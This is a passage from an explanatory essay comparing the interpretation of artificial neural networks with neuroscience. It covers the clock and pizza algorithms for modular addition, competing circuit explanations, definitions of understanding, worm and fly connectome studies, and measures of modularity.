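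Recording a few neurons was enough to predict the others far better than chance, but the method failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons needed depended on the dimensionality of the network's activity, meaning how many independent patterns combine to produce it, rather than on the network's size. If a thousand neurons all rise and fall together, the dimensionality is one. This result is encouraging for modelling large brains, provided their activity is low-dimensional. But the "brain" was itself a simulation, so the second network had the right kind of model neuron, which nobody can guarantee for a real animal.

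The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes recordings from real flies, made by Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier, that don't always match the predictions of connectome-based models. For example, many such models assume that a larger neuron responds to a proportionally larger part of the visual field, but this was not true in the flies. Cell types that shared some connections did not necessarily respond alike either. Clandinin thinks the models may give a useful sketch of what a brain area does but be unreliable about individual cells.

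### Clock and pizza

Researchers can know the exact strength of every connection in an artificial network and still disagree about whether two networks use the same mechanism. The best-known case involves adding numbers as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many of the networks represented the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and the team reported two ways of adding them.

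The clock algorithm adds angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees from the top and 3 is at 90 degrees. The total is 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, the position of 1. The network stores each point as a pair of coordinates, so to add the angles it has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. It uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on the line that runs through the centre of the clock from halfway between 12 and 1 to halfway between 6 and 7. So do the midpoints of 11 and 2 and of 5 and 8, which also add up to 1 on the clock. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, which it can do with absolute values rather than multiplication. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other.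 The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are different. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

Both kinds of network got every sum right, so Zhong and colleagues told them apart by the scores the networks gave to the correct answers. The pizza network's scores depended on how far apart the two numbers were on the circle, as the midpoint method predicts. For each of the network's three main circles, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. When the team removed all but one circle, the network's accuracy fell to 33%, and it failed completely for certain distances between the numbers.

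Which algorithm the networks learned depended on a small change in design. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with attention fixed so that it could not respond to the input learned the pizza algorithm. In blends of the two designs, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the proportion of ordinary attention increased, and wider networks needed more of it to switch.

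Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two algorithms are the same. They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, and analysed together all the units that shared a circle, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the activity filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two numbers captured more than 99% of the variation. If the clock network had already added the angles, its activity should have formed a ring. A different design, which keeps the representations of the two inputs side by side instead of adding them, needed four numbers, and its activity formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

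On this evidence, the clock network probably does use midpoints, at least in the layer that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined. But Zhong and colleagues' tests of the output scores distinguished the two kinds of network, so they may still differ in how they use the midpoints afterwards. It took two and a half years for anyone to make this case, even though these are tiny networks that do arithmetic and every weight is available.

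### Many explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a related problem within a single network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute the "exactly one of two" function from the earlier example. It was so small that they could exhaustively list possible explanations and count how many passed the tests researchers normally use.

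Researchers often look for a circuit that does the job alone, then work out what each of its units computes. Méloux and colleagues tried every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer to every test input. They then looked for ways to assign each unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activity. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

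Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for units that carry out its steps. To test a match, they set those units to the activity a different input would have produced, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching them to the network passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

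When the team repeated the experiment with different hidden layer sizes, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 with two units to 910,000 with five. No network had just one explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but the reduction levelled off after four functions.

These results differ from degeneracy, though the two are easy to confuse. The lobster circuits really were different from one another, whereas here there is one network with one set of weights, and most of the explanations of it contradict each other. These explanations can all pass because the tests are too easy. A circuit that still works after everything else has been removed is sufficient for the task, but the intact network may not rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that also require a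 reason for leaving the other parts out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one.

Nobody can make a complete count like this for a language model. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem also occurs in networks with more than a handful of units. They also consider that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network, who could use any explanation that works reliably for that purpose. But two explanations that fit equally well may give different predictions for a new input, as Networks 1 and 2 do for 2 and 0.

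### When a coarser description is enough

Mechanisms that differ in detail may still be the same at a coarser level of explanation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, which came out before the claim that the clock and pizza networks are the same, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both networks follow a scheme resembling the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

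In the networks, each group of units narrows the answer to a set of candidates in a similar but less exact way, and adding up the groups' scores picks out the candidate they have in common. Clock and pizza would then be two ways to build a group. This description leaves out a lot, but it still makes testable predictions. One is that the number of groups should grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, which McCracken and colleagues found in clock networks, pizza networks and a simpler design without attention. The description doesn't predict which sums a pizza network will get wrong when only one circle is left, because that requires knowing about the midpoints.

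A coarser description is therefore enough when it still predicts the effects of the inputs and interventions that someone cares about. For some purposes, the lobster circuits can be described in terms of a pacemaker, inhibition and rebound. This description explains why LP normally fires before PY, and why the order can reverse when LP receives mostly slow inhibition and PY mostly fast inhibition, as happened in some of the simulations by Prinz and colleagues. But it won't predict how a particular lobster will respond to a drug that blocks one type of current.

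The coarser description fails for Networks 1 and 2. Saying that both output 1 when exactly one input is 1 only restates their behaviour, and it can't be used to predict what either network does when an input is 2 or a unit is lost. The coarser description partly works for the fly models. "T4c detects motion by combining excitation with inhibition from one side" could describe both the upward and the downward models, but it doesn't specify which direction makes the cell respond.

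## What counts as understanding a network

Whether a coarse description is good enough depends on what it is for. Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, note that some neuroscientists take understanding a brain to mean being able to fix its diseases, some to mean knowing what its activity represents, and some to mean being able to simulate it. Someone can reach one of these goals without reaching the others, so it matters which one people have in mind when they say that nobody understands a language model.

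### Five definitions

Network 1, which counts its inputs using the formula r(x1 + x2) − 2r(x1 + x2 − 1), shows how much the definitions differ.

On the simplest definition, understanding a network means being able to simulate it. Anyone who can put two numbers into the formula understands Network 1 in this sense. Simulation is sometimes enough. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) gives the example of a cochlear implant, which only has to produce the signals that a healthy ear would. But a simulation can show what a system computes without showing how.

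A more demanding definition requires people to predict the effects of interventions. For Network 1, that could mean predicting which answer it will get wrong if the second unit is removed.

Gurushankar and Grover instead start with a desired change in behaviour and ask for the smallest intervention that produces it. Suppose the network should also output 1 when both inputs are 1. In Network 1, changing the −2 in the formula to −1 is enough. In Network 2, r(x1 − x2) + r(x2 − x1), the edit is instead to cut the connection from x1 to the second unit. Someone who knew only the two networks' outputs could not tell which edit to make. The question matters in practice because doctors already implant electrodes in the brain to treat depression and addiction, and need to know where to put them.

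To rule out trial and error, Gurushankar and Grover require a program that finds the intervention, has a short description and tries only a few changes on the real system. They prove, under certain assumptions, that no method can produce such a program for every possible system. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can always determine whether another program's behaviour has a particular property. People can still understand particular systems, and Gurushankar and Grover solve several small cases, including a toy version of the brain's reward network.

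In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that people understand an equation if they can say something about its solutions without solving it. Physicists can say a lot about how a fluid will flow, for example, without solving the equations of fluid flow in every case. Similarly, we can say that Network 1's output will never be more than 1, because it rises with the total of the inputs until the total reaches 1 and then falls. Gao and Ganguli would not claim to understand a brain if they could predict its behaviour only by simulating it in detail. They want a series of simpler models to show which details matter for a given behaviour.

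The fifth definition comes from the cognitive scientist David Marr, who argued in 1982 that people should analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers the system's goal and why that goal is appropriate. The algorithmic level is the procedure the system follows, including how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level is the hardware that carries out the procedure. Network 1's goal is to detect when exactly one input is 1, and its algorithm is to count the ones and cancel the total when it reaches two. Its implementation is a set of weights and the chip that multiplies them. Network 2 has the same goal but a different algorithm.

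Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that most neuroscientists are looking for something like an algorithm, although they rarely say so. Lindsay also warns against relying on the feeling of having understood, quoting the philosopher Carl Craver: "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". A better check is to design a new experiment, use the explanation to predict its result, and see whether the prediction comes true.

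### A correct explanation that explains nothing

Every neural network already has a complete explanation at the level of implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the straightforward explanation. It is a trace, meaning a full record of the calculation for one input. This is the trace for Network 1 when both inputs are 1:

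1. The first unit receives 1 + 1 = 2 and outputs 2.
2. The second unit receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and outputs 1.
3. The network outputs 2 − 2 × 1 = 0.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a trace of a network's computation is a formal proof that the network gives a particular output for a particular input. It is accurate and complete, and if it is only three lines long, it is also helpful. But a language model that uses 100 billion parameters for every token performs about 100 billion multiplications per token. Reading them at one per second would take over 3,000 years. The reader would then know why the model scored the possible next tokens as it did after one particular text, but not what it would have done if one word had been different.

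A useful explanation has to be much shorter than the thing it explains. This is possible when the system has regularities, just as one equation can replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not depend on the number of possible inputs. A short description can still be hard to understand, though. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original file but no easier to understand.

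The explanation also has to follow the steps the network takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this explanatory faithfulness, and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the right outputs. "It measures how far apart the inputs are" is a short description that gives the right output for all four pairs of bits, but it describes how Network 2 works, not Network 1.

Having a language model's weights therefore satisfies some definitions of understanding and not others:

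| Definition | Do the weights alone satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Simulating the network | Yes |
| Predicting the effect of an intervention | Yes, by changing a copy and running it |
| Finding the smallest intervention that produces a wanted change | Only by trial and error, which Gurushankar and Grover rule out |
| Saying something about the output without running the network | No |
| Describing the goal, algorithm and implementation | Only the implementation |

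### The worm after four decades

The worm has one of the smallest mapped nervous systems, so it is a good test of whether small networks are easy to understand. Randi and colleagues showed that its wiring diagram predicts the flow of signals poorly. They activated one neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes per worm, and tested 66% of all possible pairs of neurons in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6% of those tested, responded consistently enough to pass a strict statistical test, and many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response.

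The simulation based on the wiring had an R² below zero, meaning that its predictions of how strongly each pair would respond were worse than using the average response for every pair. The neuron AFD shows one way such predictions can fail. It has the machinery to inhibit its neighbour AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY because it also signals with peptides, which are small protein-like molecules.

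Randi and colleagues' atlas predicts the worm's spontaneous activity better than models based on the wiring. But it records only how other neurons respond when a single neuron is activated. It doesn't show which route each signal took, and pairs that responded were on average about two connections apart. It also doesn't show what happens when several neurons are active together. Even for one pair, the response varied between trials and worms, and sometimes changed from excitation to inhibition.

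Brennan and Proekt (2019) also had trouble with differences between worms in *A quantitative model of conserved macroscopic dynamics predicts future motor commands*. They used recordings of about 100 neurons in each of five worms. The worms could not move, but their brains still produced the patterns of activity that accompany crawling forwards, backing up and turning in a free worm. Researchers had identified the same 15 neurons in all five. Within one worm, the activity of these neurons was enough to detect when it was about to back up. But when Brennan and Proekt averaged the neurons' activity across four worms and used the average to detect backing up in the fifth, they did no better than chance. Only three of the 15 neurons behaved consistently across worms in every type of movement, even though the worms were genetically identical.

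Brennan and Proekt therefore stopped relying on individual neurons. They found that the neurons' combined activity repeatedly follows a few loops, and described a worm's state with two variables: which loop the activity is on and how far along it is. This model predicted motor commands up to 30 seconds ahead, including in worms they had not used to build it. eLife's *Why a brain is more than the sum of its parts* suggests that this may work because natural selection acts on behaviour, which leaves individual neurons free to vary.

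The loop model comes close to what Gao and Ganguli want, since it predicts what a worm will probably do next without simulating 302 neurons. But it contains no synapses, so nobody can use it to predict what would happen if a laser destroyed a particular connection. It is what *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* calls a phenomenological model, which describes observations mathematically but isn't intended to reproduce the biological mechanism.

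Haspel and colleagues argue that finding a mechanism will require measuring every neuron. Engineers who want to simulate a computer chip need a list of its transistors, a map of their connections, and a rule relating each transistor's output to its inputs. Biologists have the equivalent list and map for the worm's neurons, but not the rules, and degeneracy prevents them from inferring the rules from the worm's behaviour alone. Haspel and colleagues propose stimulating neurons, singly and in combination, while recording all the others, and pooling the results from many worms.

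The worm's neurons can form about 4.5 million different groups of three, and testing one group every 30 seconds would take more than four years of continuous recording. Researchers could skip many of these groups because each neuron receives direct input from only some of the others, but worm neurons also communicate without wired connections.

Pooling data from different worms is risky too, as Brennan and Proekt showed when their averages failed. Haspel and colleagues plan to preserve the variation by choosing each simulated worm's settings from the range found in real worms. But if a worm's neurons compensate for one another, as the parts of the simulated lobster circuits do, settings chosen separately might not work together. Haspel and colleagues list this as an open question.

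Haspel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody could simulate any entire nervous system. Simulations with every neuron in the worm or the fly brain now exist, but they don't meet the group's standard, which is to reproduce an animal's behaviour and its variability under many conditions and disturbances. Kyllmann and Keesey describe a simulation built from a connectome as a twin of the wiring, running under assumed rules in a single state, rather than a twin of the living brain. Even the worm's small nervous system is therefore not fully understood by any of the five definitions, so a network's size can't be the only thing that makes it hard to understand.

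### Three neurons that make a fly walk

Researchers have had more success explaining single behaviours than whole animals. Many animals can walk without input from the brain, so biologists have long suspected that the spinal cord, or the nerve cord in insects, contains a central pattern generator for walking. Such a circuit turns a steady signal into a rhythm. Nobody had identified one for walking in any animal until Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025) found a candidate in the fruit fly, reported in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*.

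One team simulated 4,604 neurons involved in moving a fly's front legs, none of which could produce a rhythm alone. They took the connections from a wiring map and drew the other properties at random from plausible ranges. They ran each simulation many times with new random values, so a result that kept appearing probably came from the wiring. They then activated 933 excitatory descending neurons one at a time, and only 37 made the leg motor neurons strongly rhythmic. One of the 37 was DNg100, which earlier experiments had shown can make even a headless fly walk forwards.

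DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells, too many for anyone to follow the signal by eye. The team therefore wrote a program that silenced one neuron at a time, usually a less active one. If the rhythm survived, the program removed that neuron permanently, and if not, it put the neuron back. It stopped when it could remove nothing else. In 636 of 1,024 runs, this left the same three neurons between DNg100 and the motor neurons, two excitatory (E1 and E2) and one inhibitory (I1). They produce a rhythm like this:

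1. DNg100 excites E1, and E1 excites E2.
2. E2 excites I1.
3. I1 inhibits E1 and E2, so their activity falls.
4. I1 loses its input from E2 and its inhibition fades. DNg100 is still active, so E1 recovers and the cycle starts again.

A rough calculation shows why three neurons are enough. Treat them as identical stages in a ring, each responding gradually to its input with a time constant τ. For the rhythm to continue, a signal has to arrive back at E1 in step with itself. The inhibition turns peaks into troughs, which is equivalent to a delay of half a cycle. The three stages have to provide the other half, so each must lag by a sixth of a cycle, or 60 degrees. At frequency f, a stage like this lags by the angle whose tangent is 2πfτ. Since the tangent of 60 degrees is √3,

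f = √3 / (2πτ)

If τ is 20 milliseconds, in the middle of the range used in the simulations, the frequency is about 14 cycles per second. Pugliese and colleagues got a similar figure from a simplified version of the circuit with its real connections, and walking flies take about 7 to 15 steps per second. The match is partly luck, because the real connections are unequal. The calculation also shows why one excitatory and one inhibitory neuron would not be enough to sustain the rhythm unless the excitatory one excited itself. Each stage lags by less than 90 degrees, so two stages together lag by less than the half cycle required.

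The three-neuron circuit explains the rhythm because it identifies the parts, what each does and how they interact to produce it. It also passes Gao and Ganguli's test, because someone who understands the loop can predict, without running a simulation, that slower neurons would produce a slower rhythm and that losing E2 would break the loop. In the full simulation, silencing either E1 or E2 did stop the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons did the same job. That result would have been hard to predict from the three-neuron circuit alone.

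Experiments on flies have so far tested the full simulation more than the three-neuron explanation. When the team stimulated DNg100 more strongly in headless flies, the flies stepped faster, as the full simulation had predicted. But the three-neuron circuit keeps the same rhythm however strongly DNg100 drives it, so something outside the circuit must help set the speed. Activating DNb08, a type of neuron whose function nobody had studied, made the legs move rhythmically, as the team had predicted, though the flies seemed to be feeling for the ground rather than walking.

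The most important test will be to silence E1 and E2 in a living fly and see whether DNg100 can still produce rhythmic leg movements. This requires new fly strains that let researchers control only those cells. Researchers also need to record from the cells, because real neurons, unlike those in the model, might produce rhythms on their own. Guan and colleagues found that some randomly rewired leg circuits were at least as rhythmic as the originals, so a loop that oscillates in a simulation isn't proof that flies use it.

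*Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila* (2026), by a second team led by Salil Bidaye, partly supports this result. The team reduced the feedback that flies get from their legs and found evidence that each leg has its own rhythm generator, which is consistent with Pugliese and colleagues finding their circuit repeated for all six legs. But when Bidaye's team traced the wiring from neurons that control walking, they found a different circuit of five neurons. The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* (2026) reports that only one of the five is among Pugliese's three, although two are in a larger circuit that Pugliese and colleagues found for DNb08.

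Neither team knows why the results differ. Bidaye's team looked only at direct connections, so they may have missed some neurons. But their circuit inhibits its counterpart on the opposite side, which might explain how left and right legs alternate. The simulation by Pugliese and colleagues did not reproduce this alternation.

### The case for toy models

Another approach is to study networks that are small from the start. The Transmitter's *Not playing around* defends toy models, which may have only two or three neurons. The essay compares very large models to a map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is useless because it is as big as the kingdom it shows. Its example is Centaur, a language model that researchers adapted to imitate people in psychology experiments. Centaur has more than 70 billion parameters, about 10 million times the number of neural connections in a roundworm and about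 1,000 times the number of synapses in a fruit fly. Yet many of the experiments involve only pressing a button or choosing between two options, and networks of one to four neurons can solve many tasks like these.

Toy models are also useful for checking research methods. If a method gives the wrong answer about a network that people already understand, they have little reason to trust it on a larger one. In one case, researchers used a network with just one hidden neuron to show that silencing one part at a time can misrepresent how a network works. They developed a way of silencing combinations of parts instead, and later applied it to a model with 56 billion parameters.

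Lindsay thinks it is risky to test methods on systems whose workings are already known, because researchers may steer a method towards the answer they expect, and because simple examples contain only the kinds of mechanism people have already thought of. Lindsay prefers to test methods on trained networks that nobody understands yet, and to check the resulting explanations with new experiments.

Small networks can be hard to explain too. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of competing explanations for a network with six hidden units. Some phenomena also appear only in larger networks, as the essay in The Transmitter acknowledges. For example, successive layers of an image network represent edges, then shapes, then objects. A toy model can show that a mechanism is possible or that a method fails, but researchers still have to check whether a large network uses the same mechanism.

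### Understanding as prediction

Jain and Lichtman (2026), in *From Pixels to Minds*, suggest changing the goal. They say that attempts to combine the worm's genes, development, wiring and behaviour into one account have failed because evolution has built up so many accidents and awkward fixes. People may therefore struggle to find a simple explanation by hand. Jain and Lichtman propose measuring the understanding of a neural circuit by three abilities:

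- simulating its activity accurately under many conditions
- predicting what happens when someone silences neurons, cuts connections or changes their strength
- generating artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones

They expect artificial intelligence to do much of this work, for example by estimating the strengths of synapses that nobody has measured. The definition is useful because researchers can test whether a model meets it, which they can't do with a feeling of insight. A model that predicted the effects of brain damage would also be valuable even if nobody knew how it worked.

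But by this definition, people already understand language models about as well as anyone could, which is a strange result. Developers can simulate a language model exactly and predict the effect of any ablation by running an altered copy. They can also generate new networks that behave much like it by repeating the training from different random starting values.

Using one opaque network to predict a brain would put neuroscientists in the same position. Lindsay notes that critics already say artificial models of the brain replace "one black box with another". Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a predictor of this kind to an oracle, which people can trust only for outside reasons such as its past record. A good record gives little reason to trust the predictor in a situation unlike any the record covers.

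Even so, researchers can do experiments on an opaque simulation that would be slow or impossible on an animal, which is one of the main uses Jain and Lichtman have in mind. Pugliese and colleagues found the fly walking circuit by removing neurons from a simulation with 18,416 unmeasured settings. Before they did this, the simulation could already predict that DNg100 would produce a rhythm, but nobody could say how.

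## What makes part of a network a module

Pugliese and colleagues could explain the fly's walking rhythm one neuron at a time because their circuit had only three. An explanation of a network with thousands or billions of units needs larger parts. A module is a part of a network that people can treat as separate, but researchers use the word in three senses:

- A module by wiring is a group of units with many connections among themselves and few to the rest of the network.
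- A module by function is a part that does one job, so that damaging it harms that job and little else.
- A module as a subspace is a set of directions in the network's activity, which may run across every unit.

A network can have modules in one of these senses and not in the others.

### Counting links inside groups

The usual measure of modularity by wiring is the physicist Mark Newman's score, Q. It takes the share of links that fall inside groups and subtracts the share expected if the network were rewired at random, with each unit keeping its number of links. Amer and Maul (2019) explain in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* that without this subtraction, putting the whole network in one group would always score highest, because every link would be inside it.

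Take two triangles joined by one link. There are seven links in all, so each triangle contains 3/7 of them. To work out the chance share, cut every link in half. This leaves 14 loose ends, seven in each triangle. If someone joins the ends up again at random, each end of a link has a one in two chance of being in a given triangle, so both ends are in it a quarter of the time. Adding up the two triangles gives

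Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

Other divisions of the six units score lower. Moving one of the two linked units into the other triangle's group gives 0.12, and a single group of all six gives 1 − 1 = 0. To find modules, a program searches for the division with the highest Q. Large networks have too many possible divisions to check each one, so programs take shortcuts, and different programs can find different modules.

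The highest possible Q also depends on the number of groups. For equal groups with no links between them, the maximum is 0.5 with two groups and 0.83 with six. The same score can therefore mean nearly perfect separation in one network and only moderate separation in another.

### The worm's modules

Pan, Sinha and Chatterjee (2009), in *Mesoscopic organization reveals the constraints governing Caenorhabditis elegans nervous system*, looked for modules among the worm's 282 neurons outside the pharynx, its feeding organ. When they counted chemical synapses and gap junctions together, the best division had six modules and a modularity score (Q) of 0.49. Random networks in which each neuron kept its number of connections averaged 0.26, so the worm's wiring is clearly more modular than chance would produce. The random networks score above zero because a search for the best division always finds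 some clusters that arose by chance.

The count of six modules is less certain. Another search method gave three, with a Q of 0.43. The original method gave four when the team used only chemical synapses, and 15 when they used only gap junctions.

Pan and colleagues compared the six modules with seven known circuits, for jobs such as laying eggs, sensing touch and finding a comfortable temperature. They found no one-to-one match, and no module consisted of only sensory neurons, only motor neurons or only interneurons. But the modules are still related to function. The circuits for feeding and exploration share no neurons, yet their neurons are spread across the six modules in similar proportions, and other experiments show that feeding and movement affect each other.

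The team also identified 23 neurons with many connections both inside their own module and to other modules. Twenty of them belonged to known circuits, including all the command interneurons, which control crawling forwards and backwards. So some of the neurons that matter most to the worm's behaviour also connect its modules, though partly because they have so many connections of every kind.

The signalling atlas by Randi and colleagues records how neurons respond when another is activated, which made a more direct comparison possible. *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (Dvali, Seguin and colleagues, 2024) divides 188 head neurons into groups twice, once by wiring and once by the signals in the atlas. Its method groups neurons that connect to the rest of the network in similar ways, whether or not they connect to one another, so the groups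 are not quite the same kind of module as those found using Q.

The method found 20 groups in the wiring map and six in the signal map. The two groupings scored 0.105 on a scale where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they match no better than chance. The score fell almost to zero when the method had to find the same number of groups in both maps.

Only the neurons of the pharynx clearly formed a group in both maps. They have just two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, yet they exchanged more signals with the other groups than expected from their wiring.

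The signalling groups make some biological sense. One contains nearly all the interneurons for crawling and many of the sensory neurons that detect smells, so the group could be a path from sensing to moving. The wiring puts these neurons in different groups. The atlas misses weak signals and sampled some neurons more than others, which may explain some of the mismatch. But wiring and signals still gave different numbers of groups when Dvali and colleagues made their criteria for a connection stricter or looser. Signals also pass through chains of neurons and through the surrounding fluid, so there is no reason to expect the two groupings to match perfectly.

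### When parts can be studied alone

Dividing a network into modules is most useful if researchers can study each module alone. The economist Herbert Simon, who helped found the field of artificial intelligence, described when this works, and *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (Yang, 2025) summarises his idea. A system is near-decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than the interactions between them. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the others only through their overall state. Simon's example was heat, which spreads quickly within a room and slowly from one room to the next.

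Four temperatures are enough to show this. Put x1 and x2 in one pair and x3 and x4 in another. Linked temperatures move towards each other at a speed equal to their difference multiplied by the strength of the link, or coupling. The coupling is 1 inside each pair, and a single link of 0.01 joins x2 to x3. For the left pair,

- rate of change of x1 = x2 − x1
- rate of change of x2 = (x1 − x2) + 0.01 × (x3 − x2)

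and the right pair is the mirror image.

The two temperatures in a pair move towards each other, so their difference shrinks at a rate of 2 × 1 = 2 if we ignore the weak link. The weak link moves x2 at 0.01 times the gap between x2 and x3, so it moves the left pair's average at half that rate. The right pair's average moves equally in the opposite direction, so the difference between the averages shrinks at a rate of about 0.01. Differences inside a pair therefore fade about 200 times faster than the difference between pairs.

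Suppose the left pair starts at 24 and 16 degrees and the right pair at 12 and 8. Someone who studied each pair alone would predict that the left pair settles at 20 degrees and the right pair at 10. After three minutes, these predictions are correct to within 0.2 degrees. But after 300 minutes all four temperatures are close to 15, so the same predictions are wrong by almost 5 degrees. Correcting the prediction for either pair requires only the other pair's average temperature, not both of its individual temperatures.

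A neural network with few connections between its groups need not behave this way. Heat always evens out, and a weak link has a weak effect, but a unit with a threshold can turn a tiny change in its input into a large change in its output. Training can also make a few connections carry whatever information the task requires.

### Double dissociation

Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation to show that two functions depend on separate parts: removing part A harms task A and spares task B, while removing part B does the reverse. Either result alone is much weaker evidence. If an injury harms someone's reading but not their speech, reading may be the harder task, and any injury of that size might have affected it first. Finding another injury that harms speech but not reading rules out this explanation.

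Networks 1 and 2 both output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, but they differ in their modules by function, so behaviour alone doesn't reveal these modules. Responding to x1 alone and responding to x2 alone count as two tasks here. Network 2, r(x1 − x2) + r(x2 − x1), has a double dissociation between them, because each unit handles one task and plays no part in the other, so it has a module for each task. Network 1, r(x1 + x2) − 2r(x1 + x2 − 1), doesn't, because removing its first unit ruins both tasks and removing its second ruins neither.

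### Separate wiring without separate functions

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether modules defined by their wiring also specialise in function. They built networks from two groups of 25 units, with all the units in each group connected to one another. Each group received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether they were both odd, both even or one of each. This task favours a division of labour, since each group could recognise its own digit and send the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

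The team varied p, the fraction of the 625 possible connections in each direction between the groups that existed. For this design,

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

so with 10% of the connections, or about 62 each way, Q is 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.5. They measured how far each group specialised in its own digit in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the trained network and trained a separate one to identify each digit from one group's activity. A specialised group reveals its own digit but not the other.
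- Ablation: they trained a network to identify both digits from the activity of both groups, then blanked out one group to see which digit became harder to identify.
- Correlation: they kept one digit the same and changed the other, to see how much the group's activity changed.

All three measures showed only weak specialisation even when Q was above 0.4, and rose sharply only as Q approached 0.5. An earlier version of the work, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used groups of 100 units and partly different measures. Two of its three measures did not start to rise until Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were left. A network with a Q of 0.35 could have almost no specialisation.

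Specialisation depended on more than the wiring between the groups. It was stronger when the groups had few units, and weaker when both groups saw both digits or when the two digits were often the same. It also changed while the network was running. With many connections between the groups, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate, and it kept falling if the pictures were noisy. A group of units can therefore be a functional module at one moment and not at the next.

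These networks are very small, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that their measures can miss some kinds of specialisation. When each group had its own output, one group often determined all the decisions while the other supplied it with information. This is arguably a division of labour, but the measures count it as a lack of specialisation because the deciding group has information about both digits. The measures also compare only the two groups that the team wired up, so they would miss separate functions that are each spread across both groups. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer separate functions from a moderately high Q in a connectome.

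### Modules that run across every unit

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue for treating modules as subspaces. On their view, two computations can be separate even if every unit takes part in both, because each may have its own directions in the network's activity. The question here is whether someone can switch off one computation without harming another, while superposition concerns how many features share the same units.

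They look for a way of rewriting a layer's activity as three blocks of numbers: one for task A, one for task B and one for everything else. They allow three kinds of rewriting, each more flexible than the last:

- Reordering sorts the units into blocks without mixing them.
- Rotation turns the axes, so that each new number can mix all the units, but keeps every length and angle the same.
- A bounded linear map can also stretch and slant the axes, as long as it can be undone. The bound limits how much more it stretches some directions than others.

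Suppose that a network with two units has to store two quantities, a for task A and b for task B. How it stores them determines which kind of rewriting can separate them:

| Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Simplest way to separate a and b |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | None needed beyond reordering |
| a + b | a − b | Rotate by 45 degrees |
| a + b | b | Linear map: subtract unit 2 from unit 1 |

In the middle row, ablating either unit damages both quantities, so an experimenter who looked only at units would find no modules. After a rotation, one new axis depends only on a and the other only on b. In the last row, rotation isn't enough, because the directions for a and b are 45 degrees apart and rotation preserves that angle.

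Saha and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 short tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. The team concentrated on two tasks, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

They trained each rewriting together with two simple readouts, one per task, to minimise

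error on task A using only block A + error on task B using only block B + a penalty

where the penalty keeps the rewriting within its permitted type. Each block therefore learned to contain enough information for its task. To find out whether the network relied on the blocks separately, the team set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back to the original units and let the network continue.

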